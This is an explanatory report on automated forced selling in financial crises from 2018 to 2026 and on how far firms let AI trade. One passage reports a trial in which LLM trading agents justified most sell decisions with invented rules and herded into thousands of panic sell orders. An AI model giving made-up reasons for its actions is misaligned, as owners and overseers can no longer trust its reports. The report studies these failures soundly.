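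Further checks blocked another $7 billion. An execution program then began to sell the rest in small pieces, while other controls suspended a large part of it. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes. The program was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, which probably prevented far worse damage.

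A hard limit on the total size of the order would have prevented all this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none. The bank had also loosened another limit when markets became volatile in early 2020 and never checked whether it was still suitable. One monitoring team was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts it received, and the team sent its first e-mail about the order 20 minutes after the trader cancelled it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

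Hard blocks are safer than warnings, but they require a numerical limit, and the right limit changes with market conditions. A limit tight enough to catch errors on a quiet day may block legitimate orders in a crisis, including those from firms trying to reduce their risk.

### The kill-switch dilemma

With hindsight, Knight should have disconnected its faulty program, which handled only about 1% of US share trading, within seconds. But staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted positions were coming from, and a firm-wide switch would have stopped ten times as much trading, including Knight's market making. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance is easier to write for one faulty program than for a market in which many programs are working properly but losing money at once.

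Suppose ten market makers each supply a tenth of the buy orders for a share. Each has a kill switch that cancels its orders after a certain fall in price: 1.0% for the first firm, 1.1% for the second, and so on up to 1.9% for the tenth. A wave of selling that would lower the price by 1% with all ten firms present sets off the first switch. With nine firms left, the same selling lowers the price by 1.1%, which sets off the second. With eight the fall is 1.25%, which sets off the third, and with seven it is about 1.4%, which sets off two more. With five it is 2%, which sets off the rest and leaves no buy orders. If the first firm had set its limit at 1.05%, all ten would have stayed. Every switch works correctly, and no firm has made an error. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash, when many firms' systems paused automatically at about the same time.

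Stopping a hedging program partway through a trade also leaves a firm exposed to price moves. If a bank's software has bought $100 million of shares for a client trade and is stopped before it sells index futures against them, a 5% fall in the market costs the bank $5 million that the hedge would have covered. Trading halts can have the same effect. The SEC reported that in August 2015, options on funds whose trading had paused went without firm quotes for longer than options on other funds, even after allowing for the pauses themselves. A likely reason is that options dealers could not rely on being able to hedge in those funds.

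A kill switch also cancels a firm's orders but leaves its existing positions in place. When Knight Capital stopped sending orders, it still owned billions of dollars of shares that it could not afford to keep, and someone else had to buy them.

A more selective switch could block only orders that increase a firm's risk and let through those that reduce it. The software would need an accurate record of everything the firm holds, but Knight's risk monitor was running late and giving wrong figures during the 45 minutes of erroneous trading. An exchange has even less information, because it sees only the orders in its own market. It cannot tell whether a large sale is an error, panic selling or a hedge for something the firm has just bought elsewhere.

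## 2018–2026: Forced selling driven by margin calls and rebalancing rules

A fund that switches off its trading program must still meet its obligations. It may owe its lenders more collateral, or have promised its investors a fixed multiple of an index's daily return, and it has to trade to meet these obligations. Such trades worsened five market shocks between 2018 and 2025. The rules behind them were mostly simple arithmetic, such as a leverage target or a margin formula. Some of the firms probably used AI in their trading, but neither these five episodes nor the 2026 sell-off in French government bonds shows AI causing a spiral.

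### February 5, 2018: Funds that bet against volatility

The VIX index measures the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next month. Investors can't buy the index, but they can trade futures on it. By the end of 2017, exchange-traded products with about $4 billion of assets offered a fixed multiple of the daily return on VIX futures. A 2× product gains 2% when the futures rise by 1% in a day. A −1×, or inverse, product loses 1% on the same rise and gains when the futures fall.

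Each product has to reset its position every day to keep the multiple constant. Suppose it has assets *A* and a multiple *L*. It then starts the day with futures worth *L* × *A*, where a negative number means a short position. If the futures return *r* that day:

- the position becomes *L* × *A* × (1 + *r*)
- the assets become *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*)
- the position needed for the next day is *L* × *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*)

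The product must buy the difference between the position it needs and the one it has:

rebalancing trade = L(L − 1) × assets × index return

If volatility futures rise 20%, a −1× fund that started with $2 billion has a short position of $2.4 billion and assets of only $1.6 billion. It must buy $0.8 billion of futures to bring the short position back in line with its assets. A 2× fund of the same size must also buy $0.8 billion, because its gains require a larger position. The size of the trade is proportional to L(L − 1), which is positive for any multiple L above one or below zero. Funds betting on volatility and funds betting against it therefore both buy after a rise, and their trades don't offset each other.

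Products with multiples of 2 and −1 that hold $4 billion would have to buy $80 million of futures for every 1% rise. If it takes purchases of $100 million to push the price up by 1%, the feedback factor is 0.8, and an initial rise of 10% grows to 50%. If it takes only $80 million, the factor reaches one.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reconstructed the day in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). Volatility had been rising since the previous trading day, after strong US wage figures, and anyone who knew the rule could tell that the products would have to buy just before 4:15 p.m., when they published their daily values. Other traders seem to have started buying ahead of them at about 3:30. At 4:08, 115,862 VIX futures changed hands in one minute, roughly a quarter of the whole market. The VIX rose by 20 points that day, its largest daily increase since the 1987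 crash. XIV, an inverse product, lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it under a clause that allowed closure after an 80% loss.

The selling also spread to shares, because dealers who had sold VIX futures to the products hedged by selling S&P 500 futures. The index ended the day down about 4%. The BIS concluded that the products appeared to be a key cause of the afternoon's spike, since the VIX rose far more than model estimates of expected volatility did. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a post on the Bank of England staff blog, adds that measures of volatility in interest rates and currencies moved much less. A general fear about the economy would probably have affected those too.

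The forced buying lasted about 45 minutes and stopped without a rescue once the products had reset their positions. The episode also casts some doubt on Grossman's 1987 idea that publicity makes forced trades less harmful. Traders in 2018 could estimate the purchases from public information, but they had only hours to prepare, and some used that time to buy first.

### March 2020: Margin calls and the rush for cash

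When COVID-19 began to spread outside China in late February 2020, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do in a crisis. In mid-March they began selling the bonds as well. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, examined why in *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020).

Margin calls contributed to the forced selling. The daily transfers of cash from losing to winning positions were large, and clearing houses also demanded bigger deposits against future losses (initial margin). Most of the increase in initial margin came between March 6 and 13, and some clearing houses held more than twice as much as in the previous quarter. Their safeguards for smoothing such increases seem to have delayed them by only a few days.

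Margin calls can force even a well-hedged fund to sell. In the Treasury basis trade, a hedge fund buys Treasuries with borrowed money and sells Treasury futures, hoping to earn the small gap between the two prices. Suppose it holds $100 million of bonds, bought with $2 million of its own money and $98 million of borrowed money. If bonds and futures both rise by 2%, the fund gains $2 million on the bonds and loses $2 million on the futures. These cancel out, but the fund must pay the $2 million loss in cash that day, while its gain is tied up in the bonds. If bonds then fall by 1% relative to futures, it loses half its own money. Selling the bonds widens the gap further, so every other fund with the same trade loses money too.

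ForexLive's *The financial system remains too fragile* reports an FSB estimate that this trade led to about $90 billion of Treasury sales at the height of the panic. Sources disagree about how much blame hedge funds deserve. The News International's *US hedge funds under scrutiny over role in March bond market ructions* reports that the funds' lobby group pointed out that foreign investors had sold far more. Institutional Investor's *A Harvard Researcher Found Hedge Funds Weren’t to Blame* contrasts that finding with the FSB's view that leveraged investors probably contributed to a short period of extreme illiquidity. These positions are compatible, because foreign investors may have sold most of the bonds while hedge funds sold when dealers had the least room to buy.

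Market depth in ten-year Treasuries fell to 93% below its February average. Dealers absorbed the early sales but ran into balance-sheet limits. Some high-speed trading programs withdrew from certain markets, and the people who might have replaced them were working from home, often with poor connections. Trading halts paused US shares four times that month but could not supply the missing cash.

A problem similar to the magnet effect appeared in money market funds, where companies and other investors keep spare cash. Some of these funds could restrict withdrawals or charge for them if their easily sold assets dropped below 30% of the total. The FSB suspects that investors hurried to withdraw their money before funds reached that threshold. US funds that lend to banks and companies had shrunk by $125 billion, or about 11%, by the end of March.

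Margin calls were probably not the main cause of the rush for cash. The FSB put the increase in initial margin at 2% to 3% of the cash that banks had available. The financial system as a whole had enough cash, but it did not reach the firms that needed it in time.

The stress was most acute from March 11 to 23, 2020. The Federal Reserve announced large purchases of Treasuries on March 15 and removed the limit on them on March 23, the day US share prices reached their low. It also lent dollars to foreign central banks and supported money market funds. The FSB thought it highly likely that the stress would have become much worse without central bank intervention, but warned that investors who expect another rescue may hold too little cash.

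### September 2022: Leveraged UK pension funds

Many British pension funds have promised fixed benefits decades into the future. The present value of those promises rises when long-term interest rates fall, so the funds buy long-dated UK government bonds, or gilts, which also gain when rates fall. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let pension funds borrow to hold more gilts, leaving money for shares and other assets. More than £1 trillion was invested in such strategies in 2022.

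Suppose an LDI fund holds gilts worth 100 and owes 50, so its leverage is 2. If gilts fall by 30%, it holds 70 and still owes 50, which leaves 20 of its own money and raises its leverage to 3.5. To return to 2, the fund must sell gilts worth 30 or collect another 15 from the pension funds that own it. The leverage limits and margin calls followed set formulas, although people still had to arrange the sales and ask for the money.

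When interest rates rise, the value of the pensions a pension fund owes can fall by more than its assets do, so its finances could improve overall even as its LDI fund ran out of money. Many small pension funds shared pooled LDI funds and could not provide new money fast enough.

In a letter to Parliament, Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a day-by-day account.

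| Date in September 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fri 23 | The government announces its growth plan; long-term gilt yields rise by 0.3 percentage points; LDI managers express their first concerns |
| Mon 26 | Thirty-year yields rise by about 0.5 points; managers warn of forced sales |
| Tue 27 | Yields fall by 0.2 points in the morning, then end the day 0.67 points above their morning level; managers say that several funds will probably run out of assets |
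| Wed 28 | The Bank announces gilt purchases late in the morning; thirty-year yields fall by more than one point |

The managers' warnings on Monday implied at least £50 billion of extra gilt sales within a short time, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day. Some funds had already tried to sell gilts and failed. On Tuesday evening, the Bank expected several funds to begin closing down the next morning. Their lenders would then have taken the gilts held as collateral and probably sold them too.

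The Bank acted five days after the first concerns, three of them working days. Its staff designed the purchases overnight, the Treasury agreed to cover any losses, and two Bank committees had to hear about the plan in the morning. This was fast for a public institution, but the Bank also depended on a process that slowed the sellers down. If software had started liquidating the funds as soon as their assets fell below their debts, the Bank might not have had a night to design the purchases.

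Yields fell by more than a percentage point on the day of the announcement, although the government had not yet changed its plan, which suggests that forced selling, or the fear of it, accounted for much of the earlier rise. The Bank also needed to buy only £3.7 billion in the first six auctions, although it could have bought about £5 billion in each. It expanded the operation on October 10 and 11, according to a second letter from Cunliffe. It had bought £19.3 billion by the time the auctions ended as planned on October 14, according to HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2022).

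The £50 billion figure came from managers whose funds needed help, and the sales never happened. Cunliffe says their reports implied the figure "at face value". It still pointed to a real weakness. The Bank's 2018 assessment had tested whether large pension schemes could meet margin calls if interest rates suddenly rose by up to one percentage point. In September 2022, thirty-year yields rose by 1.6 points in a few days.

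### August 5, 2024: Yen-funded trades and the VIX

For years, investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates and bought assets elsewhere that paid more. This carry trade loses money if the yen rises. Suppose a fund with $2 million of its own borrows ¥1.6 billion when a dollar buys ¥160, which gives it another $10 million to invest. If the yen strengthens to 145 per dollar, repaying the loan costs about $11 million, so the fund loses about half its own money even if its investments hold their value. To cut its debt, it sells those investments and buys yen, which makes the yen rise further.

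Weak US economic data in early August 2024 set off this loop. Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12% on August 5. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) found that falling leverage and higher margins appeared to have amplified the turbulence. Their rough estimate of yen-funded trades before the shock was about ¥40 trillion ($250 billion), which is probably too low because many of the loans do not appear in public data. Nobody knows how much of this total investors sold.

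Before US markets opened that day, the VIX jumped by 180% to almost 66, its largest one-day spike. In *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, Todorov and Vilkov (2024) judged that volatility products, the obvious suspects in 2018, were unlikely to be the main cause this time. The VIX uses the midpoint between the bid and ask prices of options, whether or not anyone trades at those prices. Suppose market makers bid $1.00 for an option and ask $1.20, so the midpoint is $1.10. If they become nervous and raise only the ask to $2.20, the midpoint rises to $1.60, even if nobody buys anything. Todorov and Vilkov found that market makers widened their quotes by raising asks more than bids, to avoid taking on too many positions on one side.

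So part of the jump in the VIX came from market makers widening their quotes to protect themselves. If another firm's software uses the VIX to set margins or position limits, wide quotes on a few options can cause sales elsewhere. Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms* reported that Cboe, the exchange group that runs the index, defended its method.

The VIX fell back to 38.5 by the end of the day, according to Market Index's *How does the ASX 200 perform after a spike* (2024), and markets stabilized quickly without emergency central bank purchases. These trades were far larger than the volatility products of 2018, but enough buyers appeared for the selling to die out, so the size of a leveraged trade is a poor guide to the damage it will do.

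### October 10–11, 2025: Crypto exchanges that liquidate by program

Crypto exchanges have automated this process the most. Their most popular contract is the perpetual future, which has no expiry date. Traders on opposite sides regularly exchange small payments that keep its price close to that of the underlying cryptocurrency. According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago.

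A program called a liquidation engine monitors each account and closes positions when the collateral runs low. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the engine might start selling after a 9% fall. If it sells before the fall reaches 10%, some collateral remains, and the exchange may add this to an insurance fund. But if the price has fallen 12% by the time the engine finds a buyer, the loss is $1,200, and the exchange draws first on the insurance fund to cover the $200 that exceeds the trader's collateral.

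Each forced sale can lower the price enough to close the next group of positions. A 1% fall wipes out traders with leverage of 100. If the sale of their positions lowers the price by another 1%, traders with leverage of 50 are wiped out too. Unlike pension funds, these traders usually have no time to find more money before their positions are closed.

If the insurance fund runs out, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable traders' positions to cover other traders' losses. In the example, another trader may have bet $10,000 on a falling price and be $1,200 ahead. The exchange closes the two positions against each other at 10% below the starting price, where the losing trader's loss equals the $1,000 of collateral. The winner's profit is therefore $1,000 instead of $1,200. Because the exchange sends no order to the order book, closing the positions does not lower the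 price further.

Most exchanges score each trader by multiplying percentage profit by leverage, then close the positions with the highest scores first, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A trader with a 50% profit and leverage of 10 scores 5 and loses the position before someone with an 80% profit and leverage of 2, who scores 1.6. Chitra has proposed replacing this fixed rule, which does not use AI, with an algorithm that adjusts after each price shock.

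#### Twelve minutes on Hyperliquid

On Friday, October 10, 2025, President Trump announced a proposed 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell to $106,560, and some smaller cryptocurrencies lost more than 75% during the day. The steepest falls happened within 25 minutes, according to a CoinDesk article republished by Cryptonewz (2025). Market makers withdrew, several insurance funds had to pay out, and large exchanges started automatic deleveraging.

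The exchange Hyperliquid publishes enough data to trace what happened there. According to Cointelegraph's *$19B crypto market crash*, it first tries to close a failing position through its order book, then passes it to a pool of investors' money, and finally uses automatic deleveraging. Chitra counted $2.1 billion of liquidations in the 12 minutes from 21:16 to 21:27 UTC. Hyperliquid's records for the day show that automatic deleveraging closed positions almost 35,000 times, in more than 19,000 accounts.

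Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, said that the exchange had worked as designed, stayed online throughout and ended with no unpaid debts. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid needed about $15 million of winning traders' profits to cover the shortfall but took about $60 million, an excess of $45 million to $52 million. He based the estimate on public data that leave out parts of the exchange's accounts, and he revised his method after criticism of an earlier version. His broader point, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, is that an exchange earns fees from heavily indebted traders while its most successful customers bear part of the cost when those traders fail.

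Automatic deleveraging can also move selling to another market. Suppose a market maker owns $10 million of bitcoin and has sold $10 million of futures as a hedge. When the price falls, the futures position makes money, so the exchange may close it. The market maker then owns unhedged bitcoin in a crash and has reason to sell it. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a commentary by the law firm Seward & Kissel, warns that losing a hedge can lead to the liquidation of the rest of a portfolio. A market maker who expects this may also leave before the deleveraging starts, removing bids when they are most needed.

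#### How much traders lost

CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* reports $19 billion to $20 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours. More than $10 billion of that was on Hyperliquid and about $2.4 billion on Binance, another large exchange. The true total may be higher because not every exchange publishes all its liquidations.

But these figures count the full value of the positions, most of which was not backed by traders' own money. At 10x leverage, liquidating $19 billion of positions uses up about $1.9 billion of collateral. An analyst quoted in PulseWire's *$19B Crypto Liquidations Didn't Mean $19B in Losses* estimated actual losses at between $1 billion and several billion. CoinDesk's figures also show that open positions in perpetual futures fell from $217 billion to $123 billion by the next day. That drop doesn't measure losses either, since it includes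 the effect of lower prices and positions that traders chose to close.

Binance and its competitor OKX also disagree about the cause, and both had an obvious interest in their version. Binance acknowledged that transfers between its customers' accounts had slowed down and that its price indexes for three tokens had temporarily gone wrong. It said about 75% of the day's liquidations had come before the index problem, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*. Loke's *What Is October 10th?* reports that the head of OKX blamed Binance's marketing for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe.

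This crash is the closest case so far to a market with no human stabilizer. No central bank bought assets, and no market-wide circuit breaker paused trading to give buyers time to return. It ended after programs had closed the weakest positions and buyers had come back. But people had written the rules and chosen how much to borrow, and Binance later credited affected users with more than $328 million. The exchanges survived partly by taking profits and hedges from customers who had done nothing wrong. If banks or pension funds relied on such hedges, the same method could spread the damage to them.

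### How long the rescues took

| Episode | Forced trades | Size | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Daily rebalancing of volatility products | About $4bn of assets | About 45 minutes | The products finished buying |
| March 2020 | Bond sales to raise cash and cut leverage | About $90bn from the basis trade | About 12 days | Central banks' purchases and lending |
| September 2022 | Gilt sales by LDI funds | At least £50bn of feared sales | 5 days before the Bank acted | Gilt purchases |
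| August 2024 | Repayment of yen loans | About ¥40tn of positions beforehand | Peak on one day | Selling died out |
| October 2025 | Liquidation of crypto futures | $19bn or more of positions | Steepest fall in 25 minutes | Liquidations ran their course and buyers returned |

The sizes measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the episodes, but the durations are easier to compare. Central banks stepped in only when the trouble lasted for days. Even in September 2022, when the Bank of England worked through the night, the time from the first warning to the first purchase was more than a hundred times as long as the whole forced-buying episode of February 2018. A central bank with a prepared plan could act faster, but it would still have to decide whether a fall in prices was a spiral or a reasonable response to bad news.

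### French government bonds, 2026

Banque de France (2026) warned that hedge funds could amplify volatility if the French government failed to reduce its deficit, although the French bond market appeared calm in June 2026. The gap between French and German ten-year yields, a common measure of how risky investors consider French debt, had widened by only 0.08 percentage points since the start of the war in the Middle East.

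Hedge funds had built up similar positions in French bonds and used interest-rate swaps to hedge most of the risk from general interest-rate changes. These trades made money as long as French yields stayed steady relative to swap rates. At the start of October, France's fiscal watchdog criticized the government's budget as too optimistic, and bond prices fell sharply. Funds cut their positions, and the gap between French and German yields reached 1.54 percentage points on October 2, the widest since 2011.

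A senior bond investor at Fidelity International estimated that hedge funds could account for about half of the recent moves in that gap, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. But the budget also gave investors who had not borrowed a reason to sell. In its November 2026 stability report, the Bank of England said only that market participants thought this selling had contributed.

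The wider concern is that the same funds now hold bonds in many countries. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes the growing presence of leveraged investors who react quickly to news. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that a shock in one bond market had become more likely to spread to others, according to *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026).

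The sell-off hardly spread this time. The Bank of England found that the markets for British gilts and for borrowing against them continued to work well, with bid-ask spreads within their historical range. France's short-term funding markets also stayed largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. The damage was probably limited in large part because most lenders had not yet asked for their money back, even though funds were losing money on their bonds.

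## 2017–2026: What financial firms have handed to AI

The rules behind the forced sales of 2018 to 2025 were mostly short formulas. In those years, firms began using AI for some of the same jobs, such as hedging and timing large sales. By late 2026, most firms used AI somewhere, but very few let it decide by itself what to buy or sell.

| Task | What AI can do | Who or what is usually in charge |
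|---|---|---|
| Research | Summarize news and company accounts, write code | People |
| Advice | Propose a trade or a hedge | A person decides |
| Execution | Choose the timing and size of the small orders that make up a large one | Software, within limits that people set |
| Hedging | Choose the offsetting position | Mostly formulas, with trained networks at some banks |
| Market making | Set the bid and the ask | Software, some of it trained by trial and error |
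| Margin setting | Predict how far prices could move | Mostly statistical models such as VaR |
| Cash and collateral management | Propose which payments to send first and which assets to pledge | People and conventional software |

### How much autonomy firms allow

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on October 26. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 86% of them used AI. Of these, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents, in which a firm could report more than one level of autonomy.

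| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some independence but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The most common agents helped with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades within a year, so most of the agents that act within predefined rules must be doing tasks other than executing trades.

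The 2% amounts to about two firms. The figure is also a share of firms rather than money, and one large trading firm can matter more to a market than dozens of insurers. Conventional programs have quoted prices and split up orders without approval for decades, and many firms would not call these programs agents, so the figure does not mean that people approve the other 98% of trades.

In February, the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body that works on standards for wholesale markets, published *AI in Trading* (2026). According to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026), the FMSB concluded that AI had become part of many trading processes but did not yet interact with the market autonomously. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reports that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in another survey had generative AI in production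 in November. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seems to contradict the evidence above. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of the total, gave the agents autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from how autonomy is defined, since 46% of the British firms would also count if it included acting within predefined rules.

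The ban on AI trading decisions at large firms also allows a good deal of automation. A person may decide to sell $50 million of shares and leave the timing to a program that has learned from past trades. The Financial Times reported in 2017 that J.P. Morgan was using such a program, called LOXM, for European shares.

### Deep hedging

A bank that sells a put option loses money if the share falls. To hedge, it sells the share short, and it has to sell more as the price drops. For the one-year put with a strike price of 90 in the portfolio insurance example, the bank should be short 0.27 of a share at a price of 100 and 0.46 at a price of 90 under the standard formula. The formula assumes that trading is free and that the bank can adjust its hedge continuously.

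Hans Buehler, Lukas Gonon, Josef Teichmann and Ben Wood proposed an alternative in *Deep Hedging* (2019). They replaced the formula with a neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training works roughly as follows:

1. A simulator generates many possible price histories, say 100,000 histories of 30 days each.
2. On each simulated day, the network receives market data and the bank's current hedge, and outputs a new hedge.
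3. At the end of each history, the computer works out what the bank has lost.
4. The computer reduces the 100,000 losses to one number, such as the average of the worst 1%. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number, and the process starts again.

The loss in the third step, leaving out the price the bank received for the option, is:

loss = payout on the option − sum of (shares held × next price change) + trading costs

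(Shares held is negative for a short position, so the hedge gains when the price falls.)

The bank chooses which measure of loss to minimize. Minimizing the average of the worst 1% of outcomes trains the network to reduce extreme losses, while minimizing the average squared gain or loss would penalize a gain as much as a loss of the same size. If trading is expensive, the network learns to leave small mismatches alone. Buehler and his co-authors tested the method in a simulated market without trading costs, where theory gives a benchmark hedge, and the network's hedge came close to it.

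A network trained this way can learn only about dangers that the simulator contains. In the simplest simulators, the price follows the same path whatever the bank does, so the network can sell any amount without moving the market. Programmers can add the bank's own price impact, but they also need to add the impact of every other trader.

Suppose ten banks have sold the same options, and each has to sell $50 million of shares for every 1% fall in the price. If sales of $50 million lower the price by 0.05%, a simulator that models only one bank has a feedback factor of 0.05, and a 1% fall grows to about 1.05%. When all ten banks sell, the factor is 0.5 and the same fall grows to 2%. Each bank's network may be well trained for its simulator, but the bank will take losses that the training hardly covered.

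Real price histories help only partly, because they include the effects of other firms' past hedging but not of programs that firms have just adopted. A bank also doesn't know how many options its competitors have sold, which is the problem of hidden selling that Grossman described in 1987. With deep hedging, even the bank that owns the network may have to run it at many different prices to list its planned sales.

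### Reinforcement learning

To train a program by reinforcement learning, its designers have to specify three things: the state (what the program can observe), the action (what it can do) and the reward (how they score it). Typical choices for two trading tasks are:

| | Selling a large order | Market making |
|---|---|---|
| State | Shares left, time left, spread, depth | Current holding, spread, balance of buy and sell orders, recent volatility |
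| Action | Price and size of the next order | How far to set the bid and ask from the middle price, or whether to quote at all |
| Reward | Money received, compared with the price at the start | Trading profit minus a penalty for large holdings |

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state, including the rewards that follow later. After every action, it updates the estimate:

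new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + value of the best next action − old estimate)

Suppose a market-making program estimates that quoting in a volatile market is worth $10. It quotes, the price moves against it, and it loses $30. If the best next action is worth $5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls to 10 + 0.1 × (−30 + 5 − 10), or $6.50. After enough such losses, the estimate drops below the value of not quoting, and the program stops quoting when the market looks volatile.

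The designers would discover this only by testing the program in volatile conditions, and more training could change the exact point at which it leaves. They could reward it for staying, but somebody would have to bear the losses. The penalty for large holdings has a similar effect, because a higher penalty makes the program sell its holdings sooner, as fast traders did in the Flash Crash.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006), Yuriy Nevmyvaka, Yi Feng and Michael Kearns used 1.5 years of Nasdaq data to train a program to execute orders. To make learning manageable, they assumed that the program's own orders would not change later market conditions. That assumption is reasonable for a small order in a heavily traded share, but it would have been badly wrong for the sale of 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010.

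### How an LLM agent turns news into an order

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: data, reasoning, strategy, and execution with controls. Suppose an agent manages $100,000, including $60,000 in a fund of bank shares, and news arrives that a large bank has failed. Software collects the headline, current prices, the account's holdings and the owner's instruction to keep losses below 5%, and puts them into a prompt.

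In response to the prompt, the large language model (LLM) returns a short structured request to sell $20,000 of the fund. A conventional program then checks that the account owns the fund, that the order is below the maximum size and that the price is acceptable. If the order passes, the program sends it to a broker and adds the result to the next prompt. The LLM produces only text, so the surrounding software determines what it can do with the money.

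The largest detailed public record of such agents comes from cryptocurrency trading. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 3,505 agents traded their owners' real money in 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes. Owners could adjust five sliders for settings such as trading activity and trade size, and write instructions in plain English. They could pause the agent or liquidate the account, but they could not choose ordinary trades.

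Software sent each agent's latest data to the same model, Qwen3, about 12 to 15 times an hour. The model had to answer with one action: buy, sell or observe. Over the 21 days, 7.5 million such calls led to about 300,000 actions on the blockchain and $20 million of trading. Of the trades that passed the checks, 99.9% settled, which is a good result for the software but isn't evidence that the trades were sensible.

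Tests before the launch revealed some odd mistakes:

- Agents cited invented rules, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. Rewording the prompt reduced this to 3%.
- Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. When the developers moved the sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.
- Agents set to the highest level of trading activity traded less than those on the middle setting, because they treated rough guidance about when to wait as a strict requirement.
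- When one token's price crashed during a scheduled event, agents issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holders were due compensation. The developers fixed this by explaining the payout before the prompt showed the crash.

The last mistake matters most for a liquidity spiral. The agents had different owners and instructions, but they shared a model and a prompt template, so many of them could misread the same event at once. The researchers also found herding in the live trial. Their evidence comes from one small, unusual market. They also work for the company that ran it, though a company has little reason to exaggerate its own agents' mistakes.

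Limits outside the model blocked trades that were too large or too far from the expected price, and the agent could not withdraw funds. But owners could set the price limit as loose as 50%, which would hardly restrain a panic sale. The listed checks also applied to one account at a time and did not measure how many other agents were selling the same token.

### Agents for ordinary investors

Retail investors may be handing trading decisions to AI faster than banks are. The US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. By September 29, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for these agents, which were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). That is about 200 uses per account each day, though many were probably requests for market data rather than orders.

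On the same day, Robinhood announced agents built into its app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes them as already available, but the company said in its announcement that they were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. An agent can use only the money in a separate account. By default, customers have to approve each trade, but they can turn this off and let the agent trade while they sleep.

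The 150,000 accounts are about 0.5% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million users. The total doesn't show how much money the accounts hold or how many customers have turned approval off, and both matter more to the market than the number of accounts. Robinhood says its agents do not give investment advice and that getting suggestions from them is like asking the internet or a friend, according to 卜 in *睡着觉也能炒股？*.

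The FCA expects firms and their customers to delegate more to AI. Its report *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and warns that the risk then shifts from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole financial system.

### Cash, collateral and margin

Banks settle large payments through their accounts at the central bank, often one at a time. A bank with $10 million available may want to delay a routine payment of $1 million if it expects to make an urgent payment of $10 million later that day. If it delays too much, it pays its customers late.

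Finextra reported on a BIS working paper in which a ChatGPT reasoning model was given cash-management decisions. Without any special training, the model responded to simulated sudden cash shortages much as a careful cash manager would, keeping a reserve, putting the important payments first and limiting delays. It made recommendations and moved no real money.

A good result for one bank doesn't show what would happen if every bank used the same model. Suppose ten banks in a circle each owe the next one $5 million, and each waits to be paid before paying. No bank gets paid, even though none has acted recklessly. This could happen more easily if every bank used a cautious agent than if only one did.

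There is less evidence that AI manages collateral or sets margins. Conventional optimization programs already do a good job of choosing which bonds to pledge. Clearing houses have to justify their margin calls to members and regulators, which favors models with a fixed formula. A learning system that predicted volatility sooner would protect the clearing house better, but members would also face demands for cash earlier.

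### Reliance on the same suppliers

Firms buy many of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. In the 2026 British survey, these suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. Their share of the systems that firms considered highly material rose from 35% to 53%. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网.

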